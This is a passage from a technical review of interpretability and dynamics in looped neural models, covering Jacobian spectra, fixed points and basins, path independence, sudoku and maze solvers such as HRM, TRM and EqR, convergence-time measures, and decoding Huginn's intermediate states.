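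One possible reason is that Huginn's attention is causal, which makes the Jacobian triangular. The leading eigenvalue for a text therefore describes a single token, while the effects that Lu and colleagues wanted to predict depend on what happens across the text. Checking which token the eigenvalue belonged to, and whether the rounding error reached that token, would test this explanation.

These measurements also weren't taken at fixed points. Lu and colleagues computed the Jacobians at states that Huginn passed through during an ordinary 32-loop run, and its keys were still changing by 1.4% per loop at the end. The Jacobian at such a state can have very different eigenvalues from the Jacobian at the fixed point the loop is approaching. In a small model that Buehlmaier trained to copy a symbol, for example, the spectral radius on two inputs was 1.24 and 1.66 at the state the model answered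 from, and about 0.72 once the loop had settled.

Other work uses the Jacobian to improve looped models rather than explain them. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) penalized an estimate of the Jacobian's spectral radius while fine-tuning the smaller Ouro model with random loop counts. With eight loops, twice Ouro's usual number, the model solved 74.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 60.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both versions did better with four loops (82.0% and 80.1%), so the penalty reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

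Yang and colleagues apply the penalty at whatever state the loop has reached, because finding the fixed point during training would take too much computation. They also use only one step of power iteration, and for a non-normal matrix the resulting estimate can be much closer to the one-step growth than to the spectral radius, as in the two-entry example. The penalty can still be useful, but we can't use its success to determine the spectral radius of Ouro's loop or whether Ouro has a fixed point nearby.

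Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that the norm of the Jacobian at the solved fixed points of their Attractor Models is generally below 1. Huang and colleagues multiply by the Jacobian at a loop's last state to compute gradients for reinforcement learning, which takes half as long as replaying and differentiating every loop. Both results support treating the end of the loop as a stable fixed point, but neither group identifies what any direction in the state represents.

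The method has been better at predicting how loops settle than at explaining what a network computes. Its successes on settling include Kim's predictions and Park and Rusch's correct prediction of how much sooner two puzzle solvers would settle without their slowest oscillation. Unlike language models, Kim's loops and the CTM each update only a single state vector. They have no row of tokens exchanging information from one loop to the next, so there is no such exchange for the eigenvalues to leave out.

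The whole RNN procedure is to verify fixed points, identify what the important directions represent, and confirm it by changing the state along them. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have done all of this on a full-size looped language model. Huginn is the obvious candidate, since most of its tokens settle. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found that changes in its state kept shrinking over 32 loops on 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, and that the Parcae models behave similarly. But the test used 16-bit numbers with two or three significant digits, too few to verify a fixed point to one part in a million. A full analysis would need higher precision and many more loops. It could start with short prompts that differ in one word, compute the blocks of $(I - J)^{-1}$ that connect that word to the token where the model answers, and test whether they predict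 how the answer changes.

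## Several fixed points for one input

For a given input, a looped model can have one attracting fixed point, several, or none. Newton's method for square roots is a loop that can do all three. Let $e$ be the injected input and let each pass compute

$$z \mapsto \tfrac12\left(z + \frac{e}{z}\right).$$

For $e = 9$, a state that starts at 1 moves to 5, 3.4 and 3.02 and approaches 3, while a state that starts at −1 approaches −3. Both 3 and −3 are attracting fixed points, and the starting states that lead to each one form its basin of attraction. For $e = 0$, each pass halves the state, so it approaches 0 from every start. For $e = -1$, there is no fixed point. Starting from 2, the state moves to 0.75, −0.29, 1.57 and 0.47 and never settles.

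If every initial state leads to the same fixed point, the input alone determines the model's answer. If there are two fixed points, the answer can also depend on the initial state, unless the decoder maps both to the same output. For example, a decoder that outputs the absolute value of $z$ gives 3 for both 3 and −3. Without a fixed point, the state keeps changing, though the decoded answer may still stay the same.

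### Path independence

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) introduced the term path independence for loops whose long-run behavior is the same from every starting state. If such a loop $F$ converges, there is a single state $z^\star$ with $F^k(z_0) \to z^\star$ for every starting state $z_0$. The definition also allows a limit cycle, a closed path that the state keeps following, as long as every starting state leads to the same cycle.

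To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run the model on two inputs from its usual start, often the zero vector, and record the end states $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. They then run each input again, starting from the other input's end state, which gives $z_1''$ and $z_2''$. The Asymptotic Alignment score is

$$\tfrac12\left[\cos(z_1'', z_1') + \cos(z_2'', z_2')\right].$$

A score of 1 means that both inputs led back to their original end states, at least in direction. In practice the researchers use larger batches.

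The score does not measure differences in the length of the states, and it can be high merely because the end states for different inputs resemble each other. It can also be low for a loop that always reaches the same cycle. The map $h \mapsto 0.5h - 2\tanh(h)$ ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03 whether it starts at 0.1 or −0.1, but the two runs have opposite signs at every step, so their cosine similarity is −1.

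Anil and colleagues checked the score by using an optimizer to search for starting states that lead the model to a different end state. On 13×13 mazes, a model with a score of 1.00 solved every maze even from the starting states the optimizer found. A model with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of the mazes from its usual starting state but none from the states the optimizer found.

They then compared each network's score with its accuracy on harder problems. The networks had trained on 9×9 mazes or on prefix sums of 32-bit strings, and they differed in depth, solver, gradient method and other settings. When run for many more iterations than in training, networks with higher scores were much more accurate. Networks with low scores got worse with extra iterations, even on problems of the size they had trained on.

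This correlation could have a hidden cause, so Anil and colleagues also retrained 12 prefix-sum networks to change their path independence directly. Starting half of the training examples from random noise and the rest from zero raised both the path-independence score and accuracy, as did training with random numbers of iterations. A penalty that pushed apart the end states reached from different starts lowered both. Any of these changes could affect accuracy in other ways, and the penalty also competes with the main training objective. Still, the networks stayed on the same trend line after interventions in both directions, which is good evidence that path independence itself affects accuracy.

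A model can be path-independent even if its state keeps moving. On mazes of the training size, one model's state was still moving a distance of 11.8 per step, compared with 1.4 for a similar model. The first model still had a path-independence score of 0.96 and solved 99.96% of the mazes.

Geiping and colleagues ran a less formal restart test on Huginn. They gave it the same text from several random starting states and found the same orbits, drifts and end points each time. This supports path independence but doesn't establish it, because runs can follow similar paths without getting closer together. For example, the loop $h \mapsto h + 2$ drifts the same way from 0 and from 1, but the two runs always stay 1 apart. A stricter test would check that the distance between runs shrinks to zero. The starting states also came from the kind of noise Huginn was trained on, so the test could miss a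 basin that this noise never reaches. A harder test would swap end states between prompts, as Anil and colleagues do.

### Maze solvers that end in cycles

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) studied the long-run behavior of two weight-tied maze solvers with input injection. DT-Net is a convolutional network trained in earlier work to improve its answer as it loops. PI-Net is one of Anil and colleagues' path-independent models. Both were trained only on 9×9 mazes. Knutson and colleagues ran them for 3,400 loops on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 states with a topological method that counts the separate clusters and closed loops in a set of points.

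PI-Net settled at a point every time. DT-Net did so on 15 of the 9×9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. It usually alternated between two points, on 79 of the 9×9 mazes and 98 of the 59×59 mazes. In a few cases it alternated between two closed loops.

DT-Net's cycles did not reduce its accuracy. Given at least 3,000 loops, it solved every test maze up to 99×99 that started at a dead end, as the training mazes did. PI-Net made some mistakes on the largest mazes even though its state settled. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and the long-run behavior of the state.

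The number of fixed points can depend on what counts as one loop. If two passes of DT-Net count as one loop, each point of a two-point cycle becomes a fixed point, and the starting state determines which one the run reaches. Both points decode to the same route, so the answer is the same either way. But a rule that stops the run when a single pass barely changes the state would never stop DT-Net, because each pass moves the state the full distance between the two points.

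A solved state may also have other solved states close to it. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports that the latent state moves much less once a recursive model has solved its puzzle. The researchers then pushed the state in the direction in which perturbations grow most. The effect disappeared within 16 steps in a model with attention but persisted in an MLP-based model. If the answer stays the same even though the push persists, many neighboring end states decode to the same solution.

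### Wrong and unstable answers in HRM

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines HRM on Sudoku-Extreme. HRM applies the same module up to 16 times, with each application called a segment. Every puzzle starts from the same latent state. Training computes a loss after each segment but backpropagates only through that segment. HRM's developers justified this one-step gradient by assuming that the state stops changing once the model has found the solution.

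On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept its answer once it had found the solution. But when Ren and Liu gave it very easy puzzles, made by blanking one row or even one cell of a finished grid, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. On some puzzles with a single blank cell, its answer was wrong after every segment. This can happen because nothing in HRM's design forces it to copy the given digits.

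Ren and Liu's results show that HRM's stable solutions don't carry over to unfamiliar inputs, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that HRM violates its own fixed-point assumption. The puzzle enters the loop at every segment, so an easy puzzle defines a different map from a hard one. The one-step gradient only requires stable solutions on the hard puzzles used in training. For it to be accurate there, the Jacobian $J$ must be small as well as evaluated at a fixed point.

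Ren and Liu plausibly attribute the failures to HRM having little training, until late in the process, on leaving an almost finished grid unchanged. It trained on about 1,000 very hard puzzles and altered versions of them, and every segment was trained to produce the full solution. Ren and Liu therefore added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the hidden digits revealed. The failures on very easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

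They also found that HRM's loss, averaged over many puzzles, falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, the loss usually falls quickly at first and then stays flat for many segments. After that, it either drops to zero within a segment or two or never reaches zero. The average looks smooth because the drops happen in different segments for different puzzles.

Plots of the latent state along its first two principal components showed four kinds of run. Some reached the solution in the first few segments. Others lingered around one point before jumping to the solution. Some failed runs wandered or oscillated, and others converged to a point that decodes to a wrong grid.

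For one puzzle where HRM had lingered before succeeding, Ren and Liu started it from many places in the plane containing the solution and the wrong point. HRM reached the solution in one or two segments when it started closer to the solution, but stayed at the wrong point for a long time or forever when it started closer to that point. They also counted how often digits repeated within a row, column or box. This count had a shallow local minimum near the wrong point, rising slightly on the way to the solution before falling to zero. Ren and Liu consider it too early to say that HRM minimizes such a count.

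To get past wrong fixed points, they ran HRM several times per puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs in which it had signaled a stop. In one version, the runs used ten sets of weights saved at different times in the same training run. In another, they ran HRM on copies of the puzzle with the digits relabeled, such as every 1 changed to a 7, and then converted the answers back to the original digits.

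| Runs per puzzle | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Several saved versions of the model | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Several relabeled copies of the puzzle | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The pattern was different on Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes. When HRM found the route, it nearly always did so early. Most failures came from instability; wrong attractors existed but were rarer.

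### Is HRM guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM behaves more like it is guessing than reasoning. Most segments seem to make no progress, the solution appears suddenly, the model stays at the first fixed point it finds, and it does better with more attempts.

A model with several basins for one input isn't necessarily guessing. Newton's method has two basins for $e = 9$, so someone who wants the positive root can get the negative one instead. The method is still correct and finds a root from any start other than 0, but nothing in it specifies which root the user wants. Similarly, HRM could follow a sensible procedure for reducing conflicts in the grid and still get stuck where no small change helps.

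The sudden jumps are weaker evidence than they seem. HRM is deterministic and repeats the same map, so a state inside the basin of an attracting fixed point can never leave that basin. In the runs that lingered and then succeeded, the state must have been near something other than an attracting fixed point, such as a saddle or a slow point. For example, under the map $h \mapsto h + h^2 + 0.01$, $h$ increases in many small steps near the slow point at $h = 0$ and then speeds up. The early steps are necessary, but a decoder that only checks whether $h$ exceeds 1 would show no progress until the end.

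Tests of TRM, HRM's simpler successor, provide some evidence that many failures are slow runs rather than trapped ones. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* reports that TRM solved 86.0% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in its usual run of at most 16 steps. It solved 98.1% when it ran for 6,400 steps and its halting score was used to choose among the answers along the way. Some puzzles remained unsolved after more than 2.9 million steps. The paper also found wrong states that barely moved and had an estimated spectral radius below 1, so some wrong answers are attracting.

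The benefit of extra attempts is also hard to interpret. HRM doesn't treat digits as interchangeable, so relabeling a puzzle changes the loop map, as does using different weights. Neither method restarts the same loop from another state. Ren and Liu did disturb the latent state directly, which sometimes let the model solve a puzzle it had failed but usually made the model unstable. Extra attempts would also help many ordinary algorithms, such as any local search that can get stuck.

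A more direct test of whether the flat period consists of independent guesses would be to add a little noise to the state at different times during that period and count how many more segments the model needs. If each segment is an independent guess, that number should not depend on when the noise is added. If the segments make hidden progress, the model should need fewer additional segments when the noise is added late in the period than when it is added early.

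Ren and Liu's evidence shows that HRM can settle on a wrong answer and often cannot recover. This is a serious flaw in a puzzle solver, but it is weak evidence about whether the steps leading to the answer are reasoning.

### Training the loop to prefer correct attractors

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) tried to shape the basins during training. They distinguish four situations. If a model has no correct attractor for a puzzle, neither more loops nor more starting points will help. If it has both correct and wrong attractors, or a correct one with a small basin, more starting points improve the odds of reaching the correct one. In the best case, the correct attractor has a large basin and more loops are enough.

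Their model, EqR, begins as a TRM-style network. Training starts it from a different random state each time and adds a little noise at every step:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + 0.95\,\bigl(F(z_k) - z_k\bigr) + 0.01\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. Random starts expose training to more of the state space and penalize answers that depend on the start. The noise is meant to keep the state from getting stuck too early. Maze-Unique, the second task in the table, consists of 30×30 mazes with exactly one solution.

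| Model and test setting | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts in training, 16 iterations | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise (EqR), 16 iterations | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| EqR, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| EqR, 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The last row shows that EqR is not fully path independent after 64 iterations, because 127 additional starts would not change the result if every start led to the same answer.

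With many runs per puzzle, EqR returns the answer from the run whose last few steps were shortest. This worked at least as well as a majority vote for EqR, but it could do worse for the baseline, which sometimes converged to wrong attractors. Huang, Geng and Kolter give a condition under which a short step guarantees a correct answer. Suppose that near a fixed point $z^\star$ the loop is a contraction with Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose also that at $z^\star$ the correct digit in every cell scores at least $\gamma$ higher than any other, and that each such lead changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance. The answer at a nearby state $z$ is then correct if

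$$\lVert F(z) - z\rVert < (1 - L)\,\frac{\gamma}{G}.$$

The condition assumes that $z^\star$ decodes to the correct answer. If the state is near a fixed point that decodes to a wrong answer, the same calculation guarantees a wrong output. Convergence is therefore useful for choosing answers only if training has made such attractors rare.

EqR seems to have achieved this on sudoku. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) ran the released model for 1,024 loops and counted a run as settled if the largest relative change in its state stayed below 5% in each of the last 64 loops. All the settled runs gave a constant, correct answer. The other 4.1% did not settle, and 96.4% of those changed their answer at least once during the last 64 loops. On Maze-Unique, 14.7% of runs had not settled after 512 loops, and 83.0% of these changed their answers. EqR's remaining failures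 are therefore mostly runs that do not settle, rather than runs that settle on a wrong answer.

Inui and colleagues propose stabilizing the answer while letting the state keep changing. Their models average the decoder's scores over all the states visited so far, and this average converges even if the state ends up on a cycle. They trained models this way with a slightly smaller latent state than EqR's. On both tasks, about half of the runs never settled, but more than 97% of those runs kept a correct answer throughout the last 64 loops. This method doesn't guarantee path independence, because the average can still depend on the starting state if there are several cycles.

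### Searching for another basin

A trained model can also search for a better basin when it runs. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) runs TRM many times in parallel, without retraining it, and adds noise to the latent state at every step. On one puzzle that TRM normally fails, none of 5 noisy runs escaped the wrong basin, but 1 of 25 and 8 of 100 did.

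The search also needs a way to identify the right answer when only a few runs find it. TRM already has a small output, the Q head, trained to predict whether the current answer is correct. On a validation set of several kinds of pencil puzzle, a single run solved 80.0%. Choosing the answer with the highest Q value from 100 runs solved 94.6%, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote. At least one run was correct on 96.0% of the puzzles. The answer with the largest basin is therefore often wrong, and the Q head can often identify the correct one.

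One long run without noise, using the same amount of computation, raised accuracy on these puzzles only from 81.2% to 83.4%. Longer runs helped much more on Sudoku-Extreme, so how often runs are trapped rather than just slow depends on the puzzles. On Sudoku-Extreme, the noisy runs raised TRM's accuracy from 87.28% to 98.75%.

How quickly a run halts can also help identify a correct answer. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes work by Dillon that reached 97% on Sudoku-Extreme by running an ensemble and taking the answer of the first member to halt.

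The state from which a search starts affects whether it finds a solution. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* collected sudokus that TRM had failed and added random noise to the final state of each failed run. This recovered no solutions at any noise level, but adding noise to the original starting state recovered some. Disturbing the state partway through a run became much less likely to recover a solution after only two steps. On these selected puzzles, the first few steps largely determined TRM's failure.

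The paper's own method changes the input instead of the state. It writes a tentative digit into a blank cell and runs the model again from the original start. In one example, the loop had nearly stopped at a wrong answer, with the state changing by only about two parts in ten million per step. After a tentative digit was added to the puzzle, the first step from that same state changed it by 22.5%, and the loop went on to the correct solution. Searching over such inputs and over equivalent versions of the puzzle solved 99.70% of Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 98.3% for noisy runs of the same trained models.

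## What the end state does not show about the computation

Two loops can reach the same fixed point by different methods. Starting from 1, Newton's method for the square root of 9 jumps to 5 and then falls toward 3. From the same start, the map $z \mapsto z - 0.1(z^2 - 9)$ climbs toward 3 through 1.8, 2.38 and 2.71. The final value of 3 doesn't show whether the loop overshot or climbed steadily.

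In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that several common ways of studying looped transformers can miss the computation that leads to the end state. They trained about 170 small models. Many of these ran a recognizable step-by-step algorithm in their early loops, but measurements on the late loops did not reveal it.

### Why late loops look alike

The argument starts from the fact that a loop applies one map $G$, with the same input, at every pass. It then assumes that the state reaches a fixed point $h^\star$ at some loop $\tau^\star$ before the last loop $T$. Since $G(h^\star) = h^\star$, every later state is also $h^\star$. The last premise is that researchers take their measurements from these late states. It follows that:

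- Skipping some of the late loops leaves the output unchanged, because those loops had no effect on the state.
- The Jacobians at any two late loops are identical, because they are derivatives of the same map at the same point.
- Any features that a researcher extracts from the late states are identical, and so is any diagram of how those features influence one another.

All of this holds whether the model worked through 20 steps before $\tau^\star$ or found the answer in one.

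Real loops usually only come close to a fixed point, but the argument still holds. If the late loops are a contraction and their steps are short enough, the late states all lie close together, so measurements on them give nearly the same results.

The skip test is even less informative than the proof implies. If the map and the input never change, skipping any $k$ loops leaves $T - k$ applications of the same map, so the test shows only whether the model could have stopped $k$ loops sooner. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test from every starting loop to find where the computation happens. That can help only if the map or the input changes between loops, as in some of their models that receive one new token per loop.

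### A test on 64 models

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 models on two tasks, prefix sums (giving, at every position, whether the sum so far is odd or even) and adding one to a binary number. The models differed in input injection, position information, the rule for the number of loops, and random seed. All of them got every answer right at the lengths used in training. On longer strings, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and four models that differed only in seed ranged from 10% to 95%.

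Measurements that compare loops could not rank these models by accuracy on longer strings. Skipping one loop never changed a correct answer in the 50 models that had solved enough longer strings to be scored on this test. The Jacobians of neighboring loops had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.99 in every model. The rank correlations of Jacobian, state and attention-pattern similarity with accuracy on longer strings were all at most 0.32 in absolute value.

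The proof explains the skip result but explains the other results less well, because the models did differ on them. For instance, the cosine similarity between neighboring states ranged from 0.59 to 0.94. These differences had little to do with generalization. Zhang and colleagues also didn't verify that the late loops were contractions, although the steps in the last third of each run were shorter than 1% of the state.

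### Convergence time

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring when each part of the answer becomes final. Let $\hat y_i^t$ be the answer that the model's decoder gives at position $i$ after $t$ loops. For an input of length $n$ that the model solves, the convergence time is

$$\tau(n, i) = \min\{k : \hat y_i^t = \hat y_i^T \text{ for all } t \ge k\}.$$

The largest value over all positions is the time the whole answer takes. How this time grows with $n$ suggests which kind of algorithm the model runs. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

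| Growth with length | Loops for 16 positions | 32 positions | 64 positions | Algorithm it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | a shortcut that computes all positions at once |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 5 | 6 | a parallel scan, which combines neighbors, then pairs of neighbors, and so on |
| Linear | 8 | 16 | 32 | a serial procedure, here solving two positions per loop |

In the linear case, position $i$ becomes final at loop $i/2$, rounded up, so 32 positions take 16 loops. If the model runs for 48 loops and its state does not change after the sixteenth, the last 32 loops add nothing. Comparing the states at loops 30 and 40 would show no change, whether the model finished at loop 16 or loop 3.

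To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained models that received one new token per loop and so had to work serially. The convergence time grew by 1.00 loops per position. But the measure only records when the decoder's answer stops changing, and the model may have computed that answer earlier in a form the decoder couldn't read.

### A moving frontier of solved positions

The main experiments used a harder task. Each token represents a rearrangement of a few objects, and at each position the model must output the combined effect of all rearrangements so far. One version uses the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and another uses 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five. In theory, a fixed number of layers is enough for the first version, and a number of loops that grows with $\log n$ is enough for both.

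The trained models used neither of these faster methods. Instead, the solved part of the sequence grew from left to right by a constant number of positions per loop. Zhang and colleagues call its edge a frontier. Its speed closely matched the slowest speed that would finish within the number of loops used in training:

| Loops in training, for $n$ positions | Speed needed (positions per loop) | Speed with four objects | Speed with five objects |
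|---|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

The rule has limits. With five objects, the models could not reach the highest speed required. On the odd-or-even task, the speed never fell below 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, presumably because attention can combine several bits as easily as one. Zhang and colleagues also haven't shown that training could have found a faster solution but didn't.

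Retraining gives stronger evidence that the training schedule sets the speed. Zhang and colleagues took models that solved one position per loop and retrained them with far fewer loops. All eight adapted, and their speed rose to about 2.0 positions per loop with five objects and 2.4 with four. Giving fast four-object models more loops in training slowed them from 2.4 to 1.2.

Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, found a similar pattern in a different task. Their models read the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and had to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the hidden state) could read the intermediate nodes one after another, although training never rewarded the models for computing them. On eight-hop questions, two of the three models with 16 loops advanced about one hop per loop and finished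 by loop 12. Models with 4 loops made several hops in a single loop.

These models also lose the record of their earlier steps. A probe could read a node well for only about two loops after the walk had passed it. The state at the end of an eight-hop walk therefore contains the answer and traces of the last few nodes, but little about the beginning of the route. The models have no exact fixed point, because they add a signal encoding the loop number at every pass, but the same loss could occur in a loop that has an exact fixed point.

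### What happens when the state is changed midway

Zhang and colleagues checked that the frontier is part of the computation by replacing the state at one position after a chosen loop and letting the remaining loops run. Later positions stayed correct if the frontier had already passed them and became wrong if it had not. The boundary between correct and wrong positions moved at the speed they had measured from convergence times.

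They also stress that the damage never spread to earlier positions. This is weaker evidence, because the architecture guarantees it. The models in the main experiments had no position information, so token order could affect their output only if each token attended just to itself and earlier ones. Attention restricted in this way also prevents damage from spreading to earlier positions.

Sesodia and colleagues ran a similar experiment, copying in the state from a question with the same links but a different starting node. In two of three models, copying the state after the second loop or later always made the model finish the other question's walk. In the third, this happened only from the sixth loop onward.

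In one five-object model from Zhang and colleagues, a position that was already solved recovered almost every time after its state was replaced. In three of their other models, the position stayed wrong at least 95% of the time, even though the input was still correct. These three models are not path-independent, because the same input can lead to different end states.

### Accuracy lost to extra loops

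Loops run after a model should have finished can lower its accuracy. Small four-object models trained with about 8 loops for 32 positions had a speed of about 2 positions per loop, so they should need 16 loops. Their accuracy per position rose from 69% after 8 loops to a peak of 97% after 16, as predicted, then fell to 78% after 48. In the five-object models that had switched to fewer loops, accuracy fell from 76% after 16 loops to 13% after 48.

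Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after $n/v$ loops, where $v$ is the speed measured at the training lengths. In their tests, this did nearly as well as choosing the best number of loops in hindsight. The rule requires a task with a known length and a steady frontier, so it doesn't directly apply to ordinary text.

The decline also limits the argument about late loops, which assumes a fixed point. If the state is still changing, that assumption fails and late measurements can be informative. Among 16 five-object models, the similarity between neighboring Jacobians had a rank correlation of −0.79 with accuracy on longer inputs. The share of a 32-position input that the frontier covered within the number of loops used in training had a stronger correlation, 0.90. This is partly expected, because a model that fails at 32 positions is unlikely to succeed at 64.

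### An answer that disappears at the fixed point

Buehlmaier gives an example in which the loop settles but the answer is lost. A model reads a symbol, then six blanks, then a question mark, where it must output the symbol. Each position can attend only to itself and the position just before it, so the symbol moves one position per loop and needs seven loops to reach the question mark. The model always ran eight loops in training.

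| Loops when tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | chance (about 7%) |
| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 12 or more, including after settling | chance |

Training made the fixed point more stable. An analyst who looked only at that point would find a strongly attracting state from which the model's decoder can't recover the answer. A new decoder trained on that state might still recover it, because the input enters at every loop and the symbol keeps reaching the question mark. Training never required the original decoder to read the symbol after loop 8.

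The slowest directions at the fixed point may be misleading here too. In an RNN they often mark a memory, and the obvious place for one in this model is the carry. But when Buehlmaier fixed the carry at zero throughout training, the model still learned every version of the task in nine of ten runs, using only the attention and MLP parts to pass the symbol along.

Much of the problem comes from training with a single number of loops. When Buehlmaier drew the number at random between 7 and 16, accuracy was high throughout that range but dropped outside it. A carry of zero no longer worked with this training. Huginn was also trained with random loop counts, so its answers should depend less on the exact number of loops than this model's do.

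### What fixed points can still explain

Zhang and colleagues' proof shows that late loops resemble one another, but the Jacobian they share can still be informative. In the square-root example, the slope at 3 is 0 for Newton's method and 0.4 for the other map, so the slope distinguishes the two methods by how they correct small errors. The slope doesn't show that Newton's method went from 1 to 5 in its first step.

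The Jacobian at the end state reveals less about how a model found its answer if the loop is no longer doing that computation by then. In the models where a damaged position stayed wrong, the damage no longer affected later positions. Their final Jacobians would therefore probably show very little influence between positions, even though these models found the answer by passing results from one position to the next.

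RNN researchers study saddles and slow points as well as end states. In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, the saddles between memories explained how the network switched from one to another. Slow points can similarly explain why a run lingers, as HRM's runs on sudoku often do. A steadily moving frontier of solved positions is harder to analyze this way, because each loop can change the vectors at the newly solved positions by a large amount, and the state may never pass near a saddle or a slow point.

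Another option is to linearize along the path the state actually takes. The effect of a small change in the starting state on the state after $T$ loops is approximately

$$J(h_{T-1})\,J(h_{T-2})\cdots J(h_0),$$

where each factor is the Jacobian at a different state. Buehlmaier points out that this product, and not the spectral radius at the fixed point, determines how sensitive a run of limited length is. In the copy model the difference matters, because the local spectral radius was above 1 at the state from which the model answered. But the product describes one run on one input, so it loses much of what made fixed points attractive, which was that a few of them could summarize a network's behavior on many inputs.

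When a model's output is defined as a fixed point, as in a deep equilibrium model, the location of that point matters. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) shows this with a sudoku solver that has an adjustable injection strength. At the trained strength of 0.47, plain iteration converged for 91% of the puzzles, and at 0.1 it did not converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few loops to a unique fixed point and would have scored best on stability alone, but that point no longer solved the puzzle.

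### Reading Huginn loop by loop

The direct way to study a large language model's early loops is to decode the state after each one. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that measured Huginn's eigenvalues, did this for Huginn with 16 loops, using two decoders. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization directly to an intermediate state and computes vocabulary scores from the result, while the coda lens first runs the state through the coda.

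Lu and colleagues gave Huginn arithmetic problems such as $2 \times 3 + 1$ and told it to answer immediately. If it worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should rise in the rankings before the final answer, 7. On 67 such problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, and on average the final answer ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues don't explain why.

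The readings also depended heavily on the layer and the decoder. After the last layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" where the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". Without written reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and stayed below 5% up to 256 loops. With written reasoning and 64 loops, accuracy was 24.9% by the strict scoring rule.

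Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of thought, but rightly don't rule one out. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested whether probes can find a digit that the model has only copied from the question. In comparisons between prompts that differed only in that digit, a classifier identified it at the last token of the smaller Ouro model 92–97% of the time, which shows that it was present there. A standard probe, which reads one prompt at a time, identified it only 15–23% of the time, where chance is 10%. So a probe's failure to find a value is weak evidence that the value is missing. Finding one is also weak evidence that the model computed it, because the probe may be combining traces of the inputs itself.

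Sesodia and colleagues add two possible reasons for the negative result. The logit lens may have missed the hops, since in their own models it followed every hop in only one training run for each loop count, while trained probes worked in most runs. Huginn's random loop counts may also prevent it from assigning a fixed step to each loop.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a different decoder, which averages the Jacobian from an earlier state to a later one over 1,000 passages and uses the average to translate the earlier state into token scores. For a prompt asking for the capital of "the country famous for sushi", "Tokyo" ranked first by loop 2 or 3 and stayed readable through loop 16. The answer to a riddle about a country shaped like a boot took more loops to appear and was read out more weakly. The decoder works only over about two loops, because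 over longer spans the Jacobians of different passages mostly cancel in the average.

These readings show the answer becoming available early, but they don't show intermediate steps. When Huginn had to name the currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, "Italy" barely appeared in the readings at any loop, and the model wrongly answered "the Euro".

Partway through a run, Wang and Reid also replaced the injected input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when only four loops remained. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top rank within about four.

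For Huginn, this is a strong reply to Zhang and colleagues. Huginn's late loops may barely change the state, but they can still compute an answer from the input. A researcher could therefore let the state settle, change the input, and watch the computation start again. The Jacobian at the settled state should also contain part of that computation. But the prompts needed only a few loops, so these tests don't show how Huginn would handle a long calculation.

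Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured something close to convergence time in eight language models. For each token of an answer, they recorded the first loop after which the model's top choice never changed. In Ouro, Parcae and a retrofitted model called Rec-OLMo, 76–89% of tokens were final after one loop. In Huginn, 33% were final after one loop, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 loops.

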